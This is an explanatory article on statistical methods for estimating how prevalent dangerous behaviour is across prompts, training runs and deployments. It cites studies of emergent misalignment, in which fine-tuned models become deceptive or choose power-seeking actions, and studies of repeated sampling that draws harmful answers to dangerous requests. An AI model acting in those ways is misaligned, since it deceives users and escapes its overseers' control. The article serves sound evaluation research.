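# Estimating the fraction of prompts, training seeds or deployments in which an AI model shows a dangerous behaviour

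## What a claim about a fraction says that an average does not

Safety evaluations of AI models usually report an average over a set of prompts, which is the share of the model's answers that are harmful, deceptive or otherwise unwanted. A prevalence claim is instead about the fraction of prompts, training runs or deployments in which the behaviour occurs at all. Neuroscientists developed methods for such claims because they wanted to know how many people in a population show an effect, as well as whether it exists on average. Under some conditions, these methods also work for language models, whose answers to the same prompt can differ from one sample to the next.

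Two models can both misbehave in 2% of all sampled answers but differ in how many prompts are affected. Model A misbehaves every time on 2% of prompts and never on the others, while Model B misbehaves 2% of the time on every prompt. An evaluator who samples one answer per prompt will record about 2% for both and cannot tell them apart. The average is the fraction of prompts affected times the mean rate of misbehaviour on those prompts, which is 2% × 100% for Model A and 100% × 2% for Model B. A model that misbehaves 10% of the time on 20% of prompts also averages 2%, so an average of 2% is compatible with any affected fraction from 2% to 100%.

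An average can also hide differences between groups of people. In *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, Ince et al. simulated two groups of participants. Everyone in one group came from a population with a moderate effect, while the other group mixed people with no effect and people with a large one. A standard comparison of the two averages found no significant difference, although the fraction of people showing the effect clearly differed.

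### The same 2% for a user, a developer and a regulator

A user who gets a bad answer from Model B by accident can ask again, and the next answer will be fine 98 times in 100. Asking Model A again will produce another bad answer. Retrying Model B also helps a user who wants a bad answer. If p is the chance of misbehaviour per answer, the chance of at least one bad answer in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For Model B, this is 18% after ten tries, 64% after fifty and 87% after a hundred, whatever the prompt. With Model A, 2% of prompts produce a bad answer on the first try, and retrying the others doesn't help.

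Real models fall somewhere between the two. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B 5,694 safety prompts, sampling five answers per prompt in one run and 150 in another. The share of unsafe answers was nearly the same in both runs, 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average but far too few to estimate the fraction of prompts that can produce an unsafe answer, because a prompt with a true rate of 2% gives five safe answers in a row about 90% of the time.

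Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, went much further, with 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples, 74.0% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5-7B started from the same 1.6% and ended at 63.9%. (Part of the rise may come from the switch to random sampling, and not from repetition alone.)

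These counts depend on an automated judge to decide which answers are harmful, and the judge can make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of perfectly safe prompts when each prompt was sampled 10,000 times. Nothing suggests that the judge used by Angell and colleagues errs at that rate, but "at least one bad answer" becomes a weaker standard as more answers are drawn. Broadwater and Broadwater checked their own judge against a human reader on 200 answers, and the reader disagreed with about a fifth of the answers the judge had marked as failures. A claim about a fraction therefore needs to state the baseline above which a prompt counts as affected.

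Model A's failures are easier for a developer to diagnose because they occur on particular prompts. The developer can collect and compare those prompts, and a fix aimed at whatever they share may remove the whole problem. Model B has no such group of prompts to study. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Princeton researchers submitted to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same point, that failures on a fixed subset of tasks permit targeted mitigation and failures that occur on different tasks in each run do not.

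In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report a case where the failures did have something in common. They mixed recipes for poisonous fish into the fine-tuning data of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and then asked each test question in a generic version and a maritime one. The maritime versions drew more misaligned answers at every proportion of bad recipes, which gives a developer a direct reason to check the training data. As the proportion grew, the models also gave more misaligned answers to the generic versions, so their pattern of failures moved some way from Model A's towards Model B's.

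*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a consistency score that can separate the two patterns, but only by a small margin when the behaviour is rare. To compute it, run each task several times, take the task's success rate p̂, and average (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks. Model A scores exactly 1, because each of its prompts always gives the same outcome, and Model B scores 0.92. For a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand answers, the gap would shrink to 0.004. The score is therefore better suited to agents that fail often than to rare dangerous behaviour.

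A regulator that allows at most 3% unsafe answers would pass both models. But Model A's 2% rate holds only for the mix of prompts in the test. If the affected prompts make up 10% of what people actually ask, Model A's rate in use will be 10%, while Model B's will stay at 2% under any mix. Model A's rate is also harder to estimate. Suppose the test consists of 50 prompts with 100 answers each. All 5,000 answers are useful observations of Model B, so its measured rate will be close to 2%. The test gives only 50 useful observations of Model A, because its answers to any one prompt are either all safe or all unsafe. There is a 36% chance that the test contains no affected prompt and reports a rate of zero for Model A.

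*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), by NIST statisticians, splits the variance of benchmark results into variance between questions and variance among repeated answers to the same question. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, gives an example from capability testing. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about the validity of logical arguments. Compared with the logic task, the table task had more variation between questions and less among repeated answers to the same question.

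### The statistical vocabulary

To illustrate the terms that follow, suppose a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on new data) and worries that it now gives dangerous advice. The developer collects ten answers to one prompt from the fine-tuned model and ten from the original model. Five of the fine-tuned model's answers are bad, and none of the original model's are.

The unit is whatever the fraction counts, which here is a prompt but could also be a deployment or a training seed, meaning one run of the training process with its own random starting point. A unit's behaviour rate is how often the behaviour occurs in repeated samples from that unit. The developer has observed a rate of 50%, though the true rate may well differ. Prevalence, written γ, is the fraction of all units in the population whose true behaviour rate exceeds the baseline. With a baseline of zero, γ is 2% for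 Model A and 100% for Model B. Changing the baseline can change γ considerably. With a baseline of 5%, γ is still 2% for Model A but drops to zero for Model B, because none of Model B's prompts has a behaviour rate above 5%.

A null hypothesis is the default explanation that a test is designed to rule out, in this case that fine-tuning changed nothing for this prompt. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. To calculate it with a permutation test, the developer pools the twenty answers, five of them bad, and considers every way of labelling ten as "after" and ten as "before". In 1.6% of these labellings, all five bad answers fall in the "after" group, as they actually did, so the p-value is 0.016. This does not mean there is a 1.6% chance that fine-tuning changed nothing, because a p-value does not measure the probability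 that a hypothesis is true. The Association for Psychological Science's *Statistics organization speaks out on p values* reports that the American Statistical Association has formally stated this principle.

The developer can use a one-sided confidence bound to set either a lower or an upper limit on the behaviour rate, which a p-value does not directly measure. At 95% confidence, the procedure gives a wrong bound in at most 5% of repeated experiments. Five bad answers in ten give a lower bound of 22%, because at any smaller true rate, five or more bad answers would occur less than 5% of the time.

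Reshuffling the labels is valid only if they are arbitrary under the null hypothesis. This condition is called exchangeability. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) informally describes an exchangeable sequence as "equally likely to appear in any order". The developer's twenty answers would not be exchangeable if, for example, a stricter judge had graded the second batch.

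Independence is a stronger requirement than exchangeability, because knowing one outcome must not help to predict another. Answers sampled in separate sessions from a fixed model are independent, but two answers in the same conversation usually are not, because the first is part of the input for the second. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) gives an example of coin tosses that are exchangeable but not independent. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and another lands tails 90% of the time, and someone picks one at random and tosses it twice. The tosses are exchangeable because heads-tails is exactly as likely as tails-heads. But a head on the first toss raises the chance of a head on the second from 50% to 82%, because it suggests which coin was picked. Results from ten prompts built from one randomly chosen template can be dependent in the same way.

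### Three claims that need three calculations

People who say that a model "shows" a dangerous behaviour may mean that the behaviour occurs somewhere in the population (γ > 0), in more than a stated fraction of units, or in less than a stated fraction. These claims are easy to confuse, but they require different evidence, and the same results can settle one while leaving the others open.

Suppose an evaluator draws 50 prompts at random and tests each one separately, with a test that wrongly flags an unaffected prompt 5% of the time. Eleven prompts come out positive. If no prompt in the population were affected, one would expect two or three false alarms, and the probability of eleven or more is 4.9 × 10⁻⁶, a figure that Ince et al. compute for the same count among human participants. The behaviour therefore exists somewhere. (Where no innocent explanation is possible, a single confirmed case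 would have done as well, with no statistics at all.)

This tiny p-value does not mean that the behaviour is common. To claim that it occurs on more than some fraction of prompts, the evaluator has to work out which values of γ would make eleven positives surprising. At 95% confidence, a binomial calculation that allows for the false alarms excludes values below about 8%. The evaluator can therefore say "more than one prompt in twenty", but not "more than one in ten" or "most".

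A claim that γ is less than some value depends on how many affected prompts the test misses, which the count does not include. Eleven positives put γ below about 30% if the test catches every affected prompt, but only below about 64% if it catches half of them. Ince et al. point out that some units may have an effect too small for the test to detect, so without further assumptions the results give only a lower bound on the true prevalence. The minimum statistic, the smallest effect among the tested units, can support claims that an effect exists or that γ is more than some value, but upper limits need other methods.

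### Equal averages in the EMERGE benchmark

Research on emergent misalignment shows how much an average can leave out. Emergent misalignment is the finding that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated prompts. Researchers have mostly summarised each fine-tuned model by one rate, the share of its answers to a short list of open-ended questions that a judge considers misaligned. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets each, producing 104 fine-tuned models. For each behaviour, they divided the change in its rate, from r before fine-tuning to r′ after, by the largest increase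 possible: (r′ − r)/(1 − r).

In 68% of 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same headline rate on the usual eight questions, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The largest difference within a pair had a median of 0.28, compared with 0.07 between two measurements of a single model on different resamples of the test items. Models trained on one set of wrong mathematics had a headline rate of 0.00, although their deception score had risen by 0.31.

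The headline rate closely tracked the average change over all eight behaviours (a rank correlation of 0.84), and pairs with the same rate had nearly the same average change. It did not show which behaviours had changed, though the differences between same-rate pairs are somewhat smaller than they look. Deception showed the largest gap in 63% of the same-rate pairs that differed by more than 0.20, and the models were already deceptive in 46% to 70% of cases before any fine-tuning. That left little room for an increase, so a 0.20 difference in deception on the benchmark's scale is a difference of 6 to 11 percentage points in actual answers between two fine-tuned versions of the same model.

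EMERGE also makes no prevalence claim. Its profiles are broken down by kind of behaviour rather than by prompt, and each combination of model and dataset has only one training seed, so the results cannot show what fraction of training runs would reproduce a given profile.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports differences between prompts within one model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code. The model answered 24 questions many times each, and a judge scored every answer from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless). The mean score per question ranged from 74 to almost 100. A question about making a quick buck averaged 80 in its plain form, 97 when the prompt used the data format JSON, and 74 with a template. To report a fraction of prompts, an evaluator has to decide whether to count these as three prompts or one.

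## Choosing the unit and the population it is meant to represent

The question about making a quick buck, with its plain, JSON and template versions, is one unit if the claim is about questions and three if it is about questions in particular formats. The choice can change the result. For example, if a unit counts as affected when its mean score is below 78, one of the three versions is affected (the template version, at 74), but the question as a whole is not, because its average over the three formats is about 84. An evaluator therefore has to say, before doing any statistics, what the unit is and what larger collection the tested units came from.

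### What prompts, seeds and deployments can stand for

A fraction estimated from a sample of prompts describes everything the source of those prompts would produce. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used an unusually well-defined source. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they instructed a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that lacked the usual refusals to write queries that might get a model to explain how to make the substance. They then sampled 100,000 queries independently. The population is every query this model would write under that instruction, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. Anyone with the same model and instruction could sample more queries from this population, but it is not the same as the population of queries that real would-be poisoners type.

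The mix of prompts in a benchmark reflects its makers' choices, which affect any fraction measured on it. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, combined 876 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, and collected 20 answers to each from several small models. He called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 answers fell into the same category (refusal, partial help or full compliance). A rough keyword sort put 112 requests under copyright, and 89% of these were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The overall fraction of unstable requests would have been lower if the benchmarks had contained fewer copyright requests. A random sample of logged conversations would represent user traffic instead, but it is harder to obtain.

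With training seeds, the population depends on how much of the training each rerun repeats. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed determined the starting values of the newly added weights and the order of the training data, while everything else stayed the same. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a safety experiment with five fine-tuning runs that differed only in the seed. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, by varying amounts. Such runs represent reruns of one recipe from one checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). If that checkpoint were unusually easy to corrupt, all five runs would share the weakness.

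A claim about the whole pipeline requires repeating pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes. For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, each taking about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They point out that results from one trained model, which they call the artifact, may not hold for the procedure that produced it. Few developers could afford ten pretraining runs of a large current model, so most claims about seeds will be about fine-tuning.

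There is some evidence that this restriction matters less than one might fear. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier work on BERT models in which changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement between models' predictions than changing the fine-tuning seed. But that work used ordinary language tasks, and the finding may not carry over to rare dangerous behaviour in much larger models.

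The word "seed" can also mislead. Larsen's "random seeds" control how a finished model samples its answers, so his five seeds are five samples from one model and don't measure how results would vary if the model were retrained.

Jones and colleagues represented deployments with system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 of them, covering a range of personalities and fields such as sales and medicine. The population is therefore a set of imagined deployments, each counted once. For real deployments, an evaluator would also have to decide whether a product with ten million users should count the same as one with ten.

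### Samples within prompts within training runs

Evaluation data are usually nested, with many answers to each prompt and many prompts put to a model from one training run. Answers to the same prompt resemble one another, so they provide less information about other prompts than the same number of answers to different prompts would. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) therefore uses the prompt cluster, rather than the single answer, as the unit of inference. In one of its experiments, 27.7% of 2,100 answers from fine-tuned models were misaligned, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the answers as independent would have given an interval from about 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide.

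The same problem occurs one level up, where it is easier to overlook. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) address it explicitly in *DANGERLENS*. They gave safety training to two versions of Qwen1.5 at each of three sizes, one of which had first been trained on 1,000 harmful examples. Both versions refused nearly all harmful requests afterwards. They then translated the models' internal states into words and counted the words that named harmful goals or methods. The models first trained on harmful examples generally had more of these words.

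Yang and colleagues took 99,200 readings from a single 7-billion-parameter model, covering 800 prompts, four positions in each answer and 31 layers of the network. But their unit of replication was the training run, and they had only three runs per model size. They averaged the readings within each run and calculated their main 95% intervals from the three run averages. With so few values, the interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, instead of the usual 1.96. They also treated the three model sizes as fixed conditions, so their nine runs are not a sample of nine from one population of models.

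Their behavioural results show why the distinction matters. After further training on 200 harmful examples, the 7-billion-parameter models that had received only safety training complied with 43.3% of 320 harmful requests on average. The standard deviation between runs was 7.2 percentage points, which is a rough estimate because it comes from three runs. An evaluator with one run, treating the 320 requests as independent draws, would have calculated a standard error of 2.8 points. That standard error reflects uncertainty from the choice of requests but excludes variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, too, the variation between training runs was roughly twice the error bar usually quoted.

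Pseudoreplication is the mistake of counting repeated observations as separate units. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a million data packets from one network simulation, which are "one experimental unit, observed a million times". It recommends reducing each run to one number and using at least ten seeds. Testing several checkpoints from one run does not add units, because they are repeated measurements of that run. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) specifies this for its own experiments.

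One training run provides little evidence about how prevalent a behaviour is across reruns. Suppose an evaluator samples a thousand answers from one fine-tuned model and establishes beyond doubt that this run is affected. If a fraction γ of all reruns were affected, a randomly chosen rerun would be affected with probability γ, so one affected run excludes only values of γ below 5% at 95% confidence. Sampling more answers from the same model cannot raise this bound, because the evaluator already knows that the run is affected. Three affected runs out of three exclude values below 37%, because 0.37³ is about 0.05, and ten out of ten exclude values below 74%.

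Some claims cover both seeds and prompts, such as a claim about the average rate over all training reruns and all similar prompts. Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap for these claims. It repeatedly resamples both the available seeds and the test examples, with replacement, and recalculates the average each time. The spread of these averages reflects chance variation in both seeds and examples. The method gives the uncertainty of an average, but to estimate prevalence, evaluators still need a rule for deciding which units are affected.

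### When a unit counts as affected

The simplest rule is a baseline of zero, so that any occurrence counts. γ could then approach 100% even though the behaviour is rare, as with Model B. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a small but non-zero probability of producing the behaviour, even when the model refuses almost every time.

A threshold avoids this. Jones and colleagues define the behaviour frequency as the fraction of queries whose rate exceeds a chosen value, using values from 10% to 90%. They distinguish this from the aggregate risk, which is the chance of at least one bad output when each of many queries gets one answer. If 10,000 queries each have a rate of 0.1%, none exceeds a 10% threshold, but the chance of at least one bad output is above 99.99%. A low behaviour frequency at a high threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that the behaviour won't occur.

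When the unit is a deployment, the rule also has to combine results from several questions. For each system prompt, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, on individual questions. They also summarised these probabilities across sets of ten questions, using measures that included the average and the lowest. If a deployment counted only when the lowest probability exceeded 50%, the model would have to prefer the misaligned action on all ten questions, so far fewer deployments would count than if one question were enough.

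Fine-tuning experiments usually compare a unit with a control. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and compared it with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. On the eight questions most often used to measure emergent misalignment, the insecure model's average alignment score was lower by anything from 2.1 points (a complaint about a husband) to 32.1 points ("What is your wish?"). The number of affected questions depends on the gap required:

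| Gap required, in points | Questions affected | Fraction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 0 | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| More than 5 | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| More than 10 | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| More than 20 | 2 of 8 | 25% |

These are observed gaps, and some of the small ones may be due to chance.

The choice of control can matter as much as the threshold. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure model scored 63.5%, which is 19.5 points below the secure model (83.0%) and 12.0 points below the original GPT-4o (75.5%). In Nadaf's experiments with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the choice of control changes the conclusion. The original model gave no misaligned answers in 400. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2%, and models trained on the same code presented as teaching material gave 4.5% to 8.0%. The insecure-code models therefore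 look more misaligned than the original model but no worse than the models trained on teaching material. Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original shows the overall effect of fine-tuning, and adding a model trained on a harmless version of the data helps show whether the harmful content was responsible.

In Larsen's data, different measures of the same answers give very different figures. Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9% of its answers. For 32% of the requests, its 20 answers did not all fall into the same category, and 14.3% of the requests were unstable by his stricter rule. With a different AI judge, these two shares fell to 27.3% and 10.4%. None of these figures is the fraction of requests that the model can be brought to comply with. A request with 20 harmful answers out of 20 counts as perfectly stable, and a switch between refusal and partial help counts as a change. The 20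 answers also mix four temperatures (settings for how random the sampling is). The share of requests with inconsistent answers was 5.1% at the lowest temperature and 23.6% at the highest, so a prompt's behaviour rate is only defined for stated sampling settings.

With multiple training seeds, the fraction similarly depends on whether runs or models are counted. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned 12 open models, all but one of them with two seeds, and called a run misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly worse than the secure one. By this rule, 7 of 23 runs (30%) were misaligned. Of the 12 models, 5 (42%) were misaligned on at least one seed and 2 (17%) on both.

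Statistical significance is a weak basis for such counts, because a test can miss an affected run. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the models counted as affected on only one seed, had a p-value of 0.051 on its other seed, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The definition of prevalence avoids this problem because it uses true behaviour rates rather than test results.

### Eight selected questions and 48 preregistered ones

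Research on emergent misalignment also shows how selection can distort a population. In the original study, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and tested it on two lists of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report that 20% of its answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers selected afterwards for showing interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 preregistered questions. Nadaf gives the same two figures and, because of the difference, states every rate with the list of questions used to measure it.

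Selection can produce a gap of this size even when all prompts are alike. Suppose each of 100 prompts has a true rate of 6%, and an evaluator collects ten answers per prompt and keeps the eight prompts with the most bad answers. Those eight will show a rate of about 22% by luck, and new answers to them would show about 6%. If prompts differ, as the gaps of 2.1 to 32.1 points suggest, new answers will remove only part of the distortion, because the selected prompts are worse than the rest.

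The two lists also differ in subject. The preregistered questions cover creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans and medical advice, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), whereas several of the eight ask about the model's own wishes and thoughts. In Schreiber and Goldstein's replication, the gap between the insecure and secure models was again larger on the eight questions, at 11.7 points against 6.5, but mainly because the secure model scored 95.7 on them and 89.9 on the preregistered questions. The insecure model scored almost the same on both lists, with 84.1 on the eight and 83.4 on the preregistered questions. These are average scores rather than shares of misaligned answers, so they don't contradict the original figures, but they suggest that the selection of questions affected the comparison with the secure model as well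 as the insecure model's own rate.

Both 20% and 6% are averages over answers, so neither is a prevalence. The 6% is the better guide to how the model behaves in general because its 48 questions were preregistered, so the results could not influence which questions were chosen. The researchers still decided what to ask about, however, so the questions are not a random sample.

### Random samples, fixed lists and adversarial search

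Only a random sample supports a claim about a population without further assumptions about how the units were chosen. The 100,000 queries of Jones and colleagues are a random sample of their generator's output, even though all of them are attempts to obtain dangerous information, because the generator wrote each one independently, without seeing how the tested model had answered the others. Without further assumptions, they support claims only about that generator's output. Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries, and they note that real adversaries may adapt.

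Prompts selected by hand can be unrepresentative of what the language model that wrote them would generate. Schreiber and Goldstein built a broader benchmark of 240 unfinished sentences for models to complete. For each of eight categories, they wrote five to eight examples, had a language model expand them to between 60 and 80, and picked 30 by hand for neutral wording and variety. The larger set avoids the problem with the eight questions, but it is not a random sample of what the language model wrote. Models may also respond similarly to sentences expanded from the same example, which affects any inference that treats the sentences as independent.

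A fixed list of prompts fully supports claims about the list itself, such as how many of its prompts produce the dangerous behaviour. NIST separates benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it allows for chance in which questions ended up on the list. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the questions it is meant to represent. But the wider interval allows only for chance. If whoever compiled the list favoured prompts that produce striking answers, the estimate for the wider universe will be too high, and no interval calculated from the list can show by how much.

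In an adversarial search, each attempt builds on the results of earlier ones, and the search continues until something works. One confirmed success proves that the behaviour can occur. The share of successful attempts measures how good the search is, and would change with a better algorithm or a larger budget even if the model stayed the same. Jones and colleagues point out that optimised prompts can expose behaviours too rare to come up in practice. They add that a search can miss common failures by looking at the wrong kind of input or stopping too early, so a search that finds nothing sets no upper limit on γ.

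## Testing whether one prompt or one training run is affected

After choosing which prompts or training runs to test, an evaluator has to decide for each one whether it is affected. A permutation test can do this without assuming any particular distribution for the answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw independent answers under the tested condition (such as the fine-tuned model) and the control condition (such as the original model), using the same prompt and settings and a fresh conversation each time.
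2. Grade every answer and compute the difference between the two groups, such as the difference in the number of harmful answers.
3. Reshuffle the labels "tested" and "control" at random among this unit's answers and compute the difference again. Do this B times.
4. Count the reshuffles with a difference at least as large as the observed one, add one for the observed labelling itself, and divide by B + 1. This is the unit p-value.

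The test relies on exchangeability, which for a single prompt follows from how the evaluator drew the answers. If the null hypothesis is true, all the answers are independent draws from one distribution, so the probability of any sequence of answers is the product of their individual probabilities, which is the same in any order. A fixed model starts every fresh conversation in the same state, unlike a person, who may get tired or learn something while answering forty questions in a row.

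The observed labelling belongs in the count because, under the null hypothesis, it is one more random labelling. Its difference is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 differences, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving it out raises the false-alarm rate. With 20 reshuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, the rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the intended 5%.

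*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* treats a permutation test as a test of exchangeability. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the two groups differ in some way, but the cause could be a software update between the two batches rather than the model's behaviour. Mixing the tested and control requests in random order, and grading them in random order too, removes many such alternative explanations.

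If two models show the behaviour at the same rate, their yes/no grades are exchangeable, even if the models word their answers differently. With scores from 0 to 100, however, two conditions can have the same average but different spreads. A permutation test of the averages can then give too many false alarms, especially if one group is larger than the other.

### Twenty answers per condition

With yes/no grades, Fisher's exact test can replace random reshuffling. It gives the exact share of possible labellings that put at least as many harmful answers in the tested group as were observed. Suppose an evaluator draws 20 answers per condition, and five tested answers and no control answers are harmful. The share of labellings that put all five in the tested group is 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38 × 17/37 × 16/36, or about 0.024. The table gives the one-sided p-value for other counts, and for the case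 where one control answer is also harmful.

| Harmful tested answers, out of 20 | p with no harmful control answers | p with one harmful control answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.053 | 0.171 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.091 |
| 6 | 0.010 | 0.046 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.022 |

At a cut-off of 0.05, the evaluator needs at least five harmful answers, or six if one control answer is harmful. If all the control answers are harmless, a prompt with a true behaviour rate of 30% produces at least five harmful answers about 76% of the time. A prompt with a rate of 10% does so only about 4% of the time, so the test misses nearly all such prompts.

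Larger samples help, but slowly. If the evaluator draws the same number of answers in each condition, five harmful answers against none are always enough, but four against none are not enough once there are more than 15 answers per condition. To have an 80% chance of getting at least five harmful answers, the evaluator needs 66 answers per condition if the behaviour rate is 10%, and about 670 if it is 1%.

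Extra control answers are a cheaper improvement when the control condition really is harmless. With 20 tested answers and 100 harmless control answers, two harmful answers give a p-value of 0.027. The chance of detecting a 10% rate rises from 4% to 61%. (Reusing the same control answers for several units would save more, but it makes the units' results dependent.)

### Testing a training run on many prompts

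When a training run is tested on many prompts, some prompts draw harmful answers far more often than others. Answers to different prompts are therefore not exchangeable, even if the tested run and the control behave identically. The evaluator should compute the difference between the two for each prompt, average these differences, and reshuffle the "tested" and "control" labels only among answers to the same prompt. *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, written for brain imaging, describes the general rule, which is to divide the data into blocks and permute only within each block.

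Reshuffling labels across prompts can indicate a difference between models that behave the same. Suppose one prompt draws harmful answers 80% of the time from both models and another never does. Because some requests failed, the evaluator has 15 answers from the tested model and 5 from the control on the first prompt, and 5 and 15 on the second. The tested model will then have about 12 harmful answers and the control about 4. Reshuffling all forty labels together gives a p-value of 0.011, although the models behave the same on both prompts.

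Reshuffling answers across prompts can also hide a real effect. Suppose the tested run and the comparison model each answer 20 prompts once. Both give harmful answers to ten prompts, only the tested run does so on another five, and neither does on the last five. Reshuffling across prompts compares 15 harmful answers with 10 and gives a p-value of 0.095. Reshuffling within each prompt can only swap the two answers, which changes the result only for the five prompts where they differ. If the two models did not differ, the probability that all five of those harmful answers would come from the tested run is 1/32, or 0.031.

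This last calculation is a sign test. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) uses one to compare two versions of a model on pairs of answers in which exactly one is correct. If the change to the model had no effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to favour either version.

Reshuffling within prompts can also show whether another statistical method gives too many false alarms. *Measured or Real?* (2026) took real benchmark results and randomly reassigned the models' scores within each question, so that no model was truly better than another. Its method for comparing models should then find a false difference at most 5% of the time. On each of four benchmarks, it found one in 5.0% to 7.0% of 200 reshuffles. Chance could explain the excess over 5%.

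Schreiber and Goldstein collected three answers to each of their 240 prompts and compared the insecure and secure models' mean scores with Welch's t-test, a standard test for comparing two averages. This test ignores which prompt each answer came from. Because both models answered every prompt equally often, that cannot produce the false effect described above, but it can make a real difference harder to detect. Comparing the models' answers within each prompt might have given a clearer result for Llama-3.1-70B, where the difference just missed significance on one seed.

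A small p-value shows that two particular models differ, but not that the insecure code caused the difference. On one seed of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the secure-code version was more misaligned than the insecure-code version, with a p-value of 0.038. This may be chance, since there were 23 such comparisons, but training runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to the harmful data. A stricter test would compare the tested run with many control runs. If the tested run were no different from 19 controls, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the most harmful, so a p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 controls.

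### A published test for changes in meaning

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) presents a permutation test for whether a change to a prompt changes the meaning of the answers. The test needs no definition of harm. The evaluator draws k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one, and a second model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The evaluator then measures the similarity between pairs of original answers, and between original and altered answers. If the alteration has no effect, these two sets of similarities should have similar distributions. The test statistic is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are.

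The test then reshuffles the answers between the two groups and recomputes all the similarities. Reshuffling the similarities directly would be invalid because similarities that share an answer are correlated. The p-value is (1 + count)/(1 + B), as in the procedure above.

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question with and without an instruction to act in a role. They expected roles such as comedian or child to affect the answers, but not medical roles such as doctor or nurse. GPT-4's results were fairly close to this. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect, and two of the four other roles did (comedian and reviewer for a machine-learning conference). But for the small model Gemma-2-9B, three of the medical roles had significant effects and none of the others did. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust.

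The results depend heavily on which embedding model the test uses to measure meaning. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect with the embedding model used in most of the experiments, but all four did with each of three other embedding models. The test can also miss large differences. When Rauba and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and compared eight other models with GPT-4, only two differed significantly, and these did not include GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019.

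This test is broader than an evaluator needs for a prevalence claim about dangerous behaviour. It can detect changes in meaning or style that may not make the model more dangerous, such as answering in a comedian's voice. To test for harm specifically, the evaluator can use the same reshuffling with the count of harmful answers as the statistic. The broader test is more useful for finding changes that nobody thought to look for.

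### When one occurrence is enough

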